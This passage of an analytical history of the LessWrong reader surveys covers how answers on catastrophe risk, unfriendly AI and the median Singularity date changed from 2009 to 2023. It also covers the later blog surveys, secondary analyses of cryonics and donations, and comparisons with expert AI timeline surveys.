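The drop in turnout from 2013 to 2014 probably doesn't mean much, because the 2013 survey stayed open for 40 days and the 2014 survey for only 27. Yvain estimated that thirteen more days at ten responses a day would have nearly closed the gap, though he admitted that ten a day was generous.

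The median chance of avoiding a catastrophe was 80% in five consecutive surveys, which makes it even more likely that the 2014 figure was a chance of survival. Yvain labeled the same item "No catastrophic risk" in his 2012 results. The 2016 form, most of which he had written, asked for the probability that humanity "will make it to 2100 without any catastrophe" that kills more than 90% of people.

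The percentages for unfriendly AI aren't directly comparable, because those up to 2014 are shares of all respondents, while the 2016 figure is a share of those who answered the question. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* compared them without adjustment and found that AI had gained one percentage point since 2014 and nuclear war 4.8. If we count only people who picked one of the eight listed dangers, AI's share was 18.3% in 2011, 14.7% in 2012, 15.4% in 2013, and 17.6% in both 2014 and 2016. Nuclear war still rose by 3.9 points between 2014 and 2016, which is more than chance would easily produce. Bioengineered pandemics were the most common choice in all five surveys.

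### Why the expected wait grew

Readers' median prediction for the Singularity moved from 2067 in the 2009 survey to 2090 in the 2014 survey, so the expected wait grew from 58 years to 76. If the median had stayed at 2067, the wait would have fallen to 53 years.

The change in the question's wording probably did not cause the median to move from 2080 in 2011 to 2089 in 2013. Yvain's later instruction to assume that a Singularity happens should have led sceptics to give earlier years. But it could have made the median later if it persuaded sceptics to name a distant year instead of leaving the question blank.

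A change in who answered is a more plausible explanation. In the discussion of *2011 Survey Results*, a reader combined karma, time in the community and how much of the Sequences people had read into one measure of attachment to LessWrong, and compared it with the other answers of 822 respondents. More attached respondents expected the Singularity sooner and were more likely to name a year for it. They were also more likely to choose unfriendly AI as the top danger, and they gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding catastrophe. These relationships were all significant at the 1% level, although the one with the Singularity date was significant only after the reader trimmed extreme answers.

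If engaged readers were more likely to fill in the 2014 survey, its results probably overstate how worried the forum as a whole was about AI.

The 166 people who answered in 2009, a few months after the site opened, were probably more committed on average than the 1,090 who answered in 2011. Adding casual readers would have pushed the median Singularity date later. But Yvain noted in 2011 that most probability answers were within one or two points of their 2009 values, so the newcomers can't have been very different on most subjects. After 2011 the sample seems, if anything, to have become more committed. The share who had read nearly all the Sequences rose from 23.2% to 28.4% by 2014, which should have pulled the median date earlier.

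The 2009 median is also imprecise. If the answers that year were as spread out as in 2011, when half fell between 2050 and 2150, a median from 166 people would have a standard error of about seven years. The 13-year rise from 2067 to 2080 is a little under two standard errors, so chance could explain much of it.

The later move from 2080 to about 2090 came from much larger samples, but many respondents choose round numbers such as 2080, 2090 or 2100, so a few changed answers can move the median by ten years. Readers may have become slightly less optimistic about the pace of AI between 2009 and 2014, but the 18-year difference probably exaggerates the change.

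### The break after 2014

Nobody ran a LessWrong survey in 2015. When the series resumed in March 2016, a forum user called Elo and the analyst JD ran it. Alexander commented under the launch post, *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), that he fully endorsed the project. He said Elo had tried hard to involve him, but that he had procrastinated and then forgotten. His comment doesn't explain why there was no survey in 2015.

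He hadn't lost interest in surveys. The companion form he gave to Slate Star Codex readers in 2014 became the first of a separate series, which he continued at his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. The blog surveys soon dwarfed the LessWrong ones:

| Year | LessWrong survey | Alexander's blog survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,503 | 649 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | none |
| 2017 | about 300 | 5,500 |
| 2018 | none | 8,077 |
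| 2019 | none | 8,171 |
| 2020 | 61 | 8,043 |
| 2022 | 186 | 7,341 |
| 2023 | 558 | none |
| 2024 | 279 | 5,981 |

The 2016 survey was aimed at the LessWrong diaspora, people from the community who had moved to other blogs and sites. JD thought the record turnout of 3,083 fitted the idea that the community had migrated rather than shrunk. In a breakdown of effective altruists by community, JD counted 354 respondents active on LessWrong and 837 active on Slate Star Codex. The sample was certainly different from the 2014 one, so the higher turnout doesn't show that LessWrong's readership had doubled.

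Despite the new audience, the answers about AI were much the same. JD thought the median Singularity year of 2080 had hardly changed from the 2014 survey. People in the wider network seem to have shared the forum's views on AI, or else differences between groups within the network cancelled out.

JD also asked when most people in the respondent's country would have trouble finding work because of automation. The median answer was 2050, thirty years before the median date for the Singularity.

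Later organisers had much smaller samples. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 186 people answered that year's form in 28 days. The organiser hoped for 1,000 responses in 2024 but got 279, and blamed this mostly on being too busy in December to promote the survey. Alexander could reach people more easily because every subscriber to his blog got the survey by email. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) reports 5,981 responses.

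By 2023 respondents expected the Singularity much sooner. The median date was 2040, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2033 and 2060. Three quarters of the answers were 2060 or earlier, compared with a quarter of the years named in 2014. The median estimate of the chance of avoiding a global catastrophe fell from 80% in 2014 to 65% in 2023.

Some of the fifty-year change since 2014 could come from a change in the sample. Of those who gave their field in 2023, 15.6% worked or studied in AI, compared with 2.8% of all respondents in 2014, and 38.2% had read nearly all of the Sequences. But even if 15.6% of the 397 people who dated the Singularity were in AI, and all of them gave a year before 2040, removing them would raise the median only to about 2046, assuming the answers between 2040 and 2060 were evenly spread. Most of the change must therefore have another cause, and the rapid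 progress of AI is the obvious candidate.

### What others did with the data

Because Yvain released the raw data, other people could combine several years of results to study questions he hadn't settled, including one about cryonics. The reader who measured attachment to LessWrong in 2011 found that more attached members gave cryonics a lower chance of working but were more likely to have signed up for it or to be considering it.

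Someone suggested that this could be a fluke, or that long-time members might be older and richer, better at carrying out their plans, or more willing to pay for something unlikely to work. The first reader then found that attached members were less likely to give cryonics a chance above 50%, but no more or less likely to give it one below 10%. Their average was therefore lower because fewer of them were enthusiasts, not because more were firm sceptics.

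Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who keeps copies of the data files, studied the subject using the surveys from 2009 to 2014. Yvain had asked about karma, the chance of cryonics working and cryonics membership in every survey, but his other questions about involvement kept changing. The 2009 data, for example, have no question on meetups. Karma alone is a poor measure of experience, since half of the 2014 respondents had none.

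Gwern proposed treating experience as a latent variable, a trait we estimate from several imperfect signs rather than measure directly. Someone with high karma, many years on the site and regular meetup attendance would get a high estimate. Software for this kind of model can also handle missing data, so a year could be included even if its survey left out one of the questions. But many people took the survey more than once, so pooling the years and treating their repeated answers as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

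Gwern also used the 2013 and 2014 data to analyze donations by effective altruists. In 2013, people who called themselves effective altruists had given an average of $2,503 to charity over the past year, compared with $523 for everyone else. As with the gifts to MIRI, the typical donor gave far less than the average. Gwern examined how donations varied with age and income, and concluded that the typical donation was low largely because so many effective altruists were still young and earning little.

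If that's right, the same people should give more as their careers progress. But survey data of this kind can't easily show that effective altruism makes people generous. One 2013 respondent agreed with the movement's philosophy but decided not to claim the label after being reminded that they had given nothing that year. If others did the same, people who claimed the label would have given more on average even if the movement had no effect on anyone's giving.

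### Comparison with expert surveys

The expert survey closest in time to the 2014 results is a poll that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI, and 170 replied. Because only invited people could take part, Müller and Bostrom could calculate a response rate, which Yvain could not.

Müller and Bostrom asked experts about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance of this was around 2040 to 2050, some forty or fifty years before the LessWrong median for the Singularity, but the Singularity is a more demanding milestone. The experts expected machines to greatly exceed human abilities within another thirty years, which suggests a date of roughly 2070 or 2080, though medians for two steps don't simply add up. On this comparison, LessWrong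 readers expected slightly later dates than the experts.

The experts may not have been typical of their field either. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, a collection by a research group that studies the future of AI, warns that several early surveys probably included too many people who expected human-level AI soon. Participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, but there were only 21 of them, and their attendance suggests that they took the idea seriously.

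The form of the question can also shift the answers by many years. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that some AI researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, while others gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years. The first group's combined forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 29 years, and the second group's was 46. Yvain asked for the year with even odds, the form that produced earlier dates. If he had asked how likely a Singularity was by 2050 or 2100, the answers might well have implied a median later than 2090.

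AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and their combined forecast for such machines was 2047. Their forecast for when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though the two milestones sound almost the same. LessWrong readers and experts were also forecasting different events, so a difference of ten or twenty years between them means very little.

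The 2023 LessWrong survey shows a similar but smaller gap. Its respondents' median estimate was 2030 for AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts and 2040 for the Singularity.

| Date | Who answered | What they were dating | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people in AI and related fields | Machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2014 | 1,177 LessWrong readers | The Singularity, if it ever comes | 2090 |
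| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| 2023 | 397 LessWrong readers | The Singularity, if it ever comes | 2040 |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Artificial general intelligence | 2033 |

Estimates of catastrophe are even harder to compare. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* summarises Müller and Bostrom's results as about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI among people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields, and about 7% among ordinary technical researchers. The typical LessWrong respondent in 2014 also put the risk at 20%, but for a catastrophe from any cause, so the typical reader was probably less worried about AI than the philosophers.

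The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Disempowerment would include everyone surviving but humanity permanently losing control of its fate, which wouldn't count as a catastrophe on the LessWrong form. A plague that killed 95% of people and left the rest to rebuild would count on the LessWrong form but not in the 2026 survey. The safety leaders had also chosen to work on AI safety, so they were probably more worried than most people in AI.

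Forecast dates have continued to move earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small group of specialist forecasters, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group was forecasting a different milestone and is much narrower than the survey's respondents, so its figure isn't directly comparable to the LessWrong median. But 2028 is 32 years earlier than the lower quartile of the 2014 answers.
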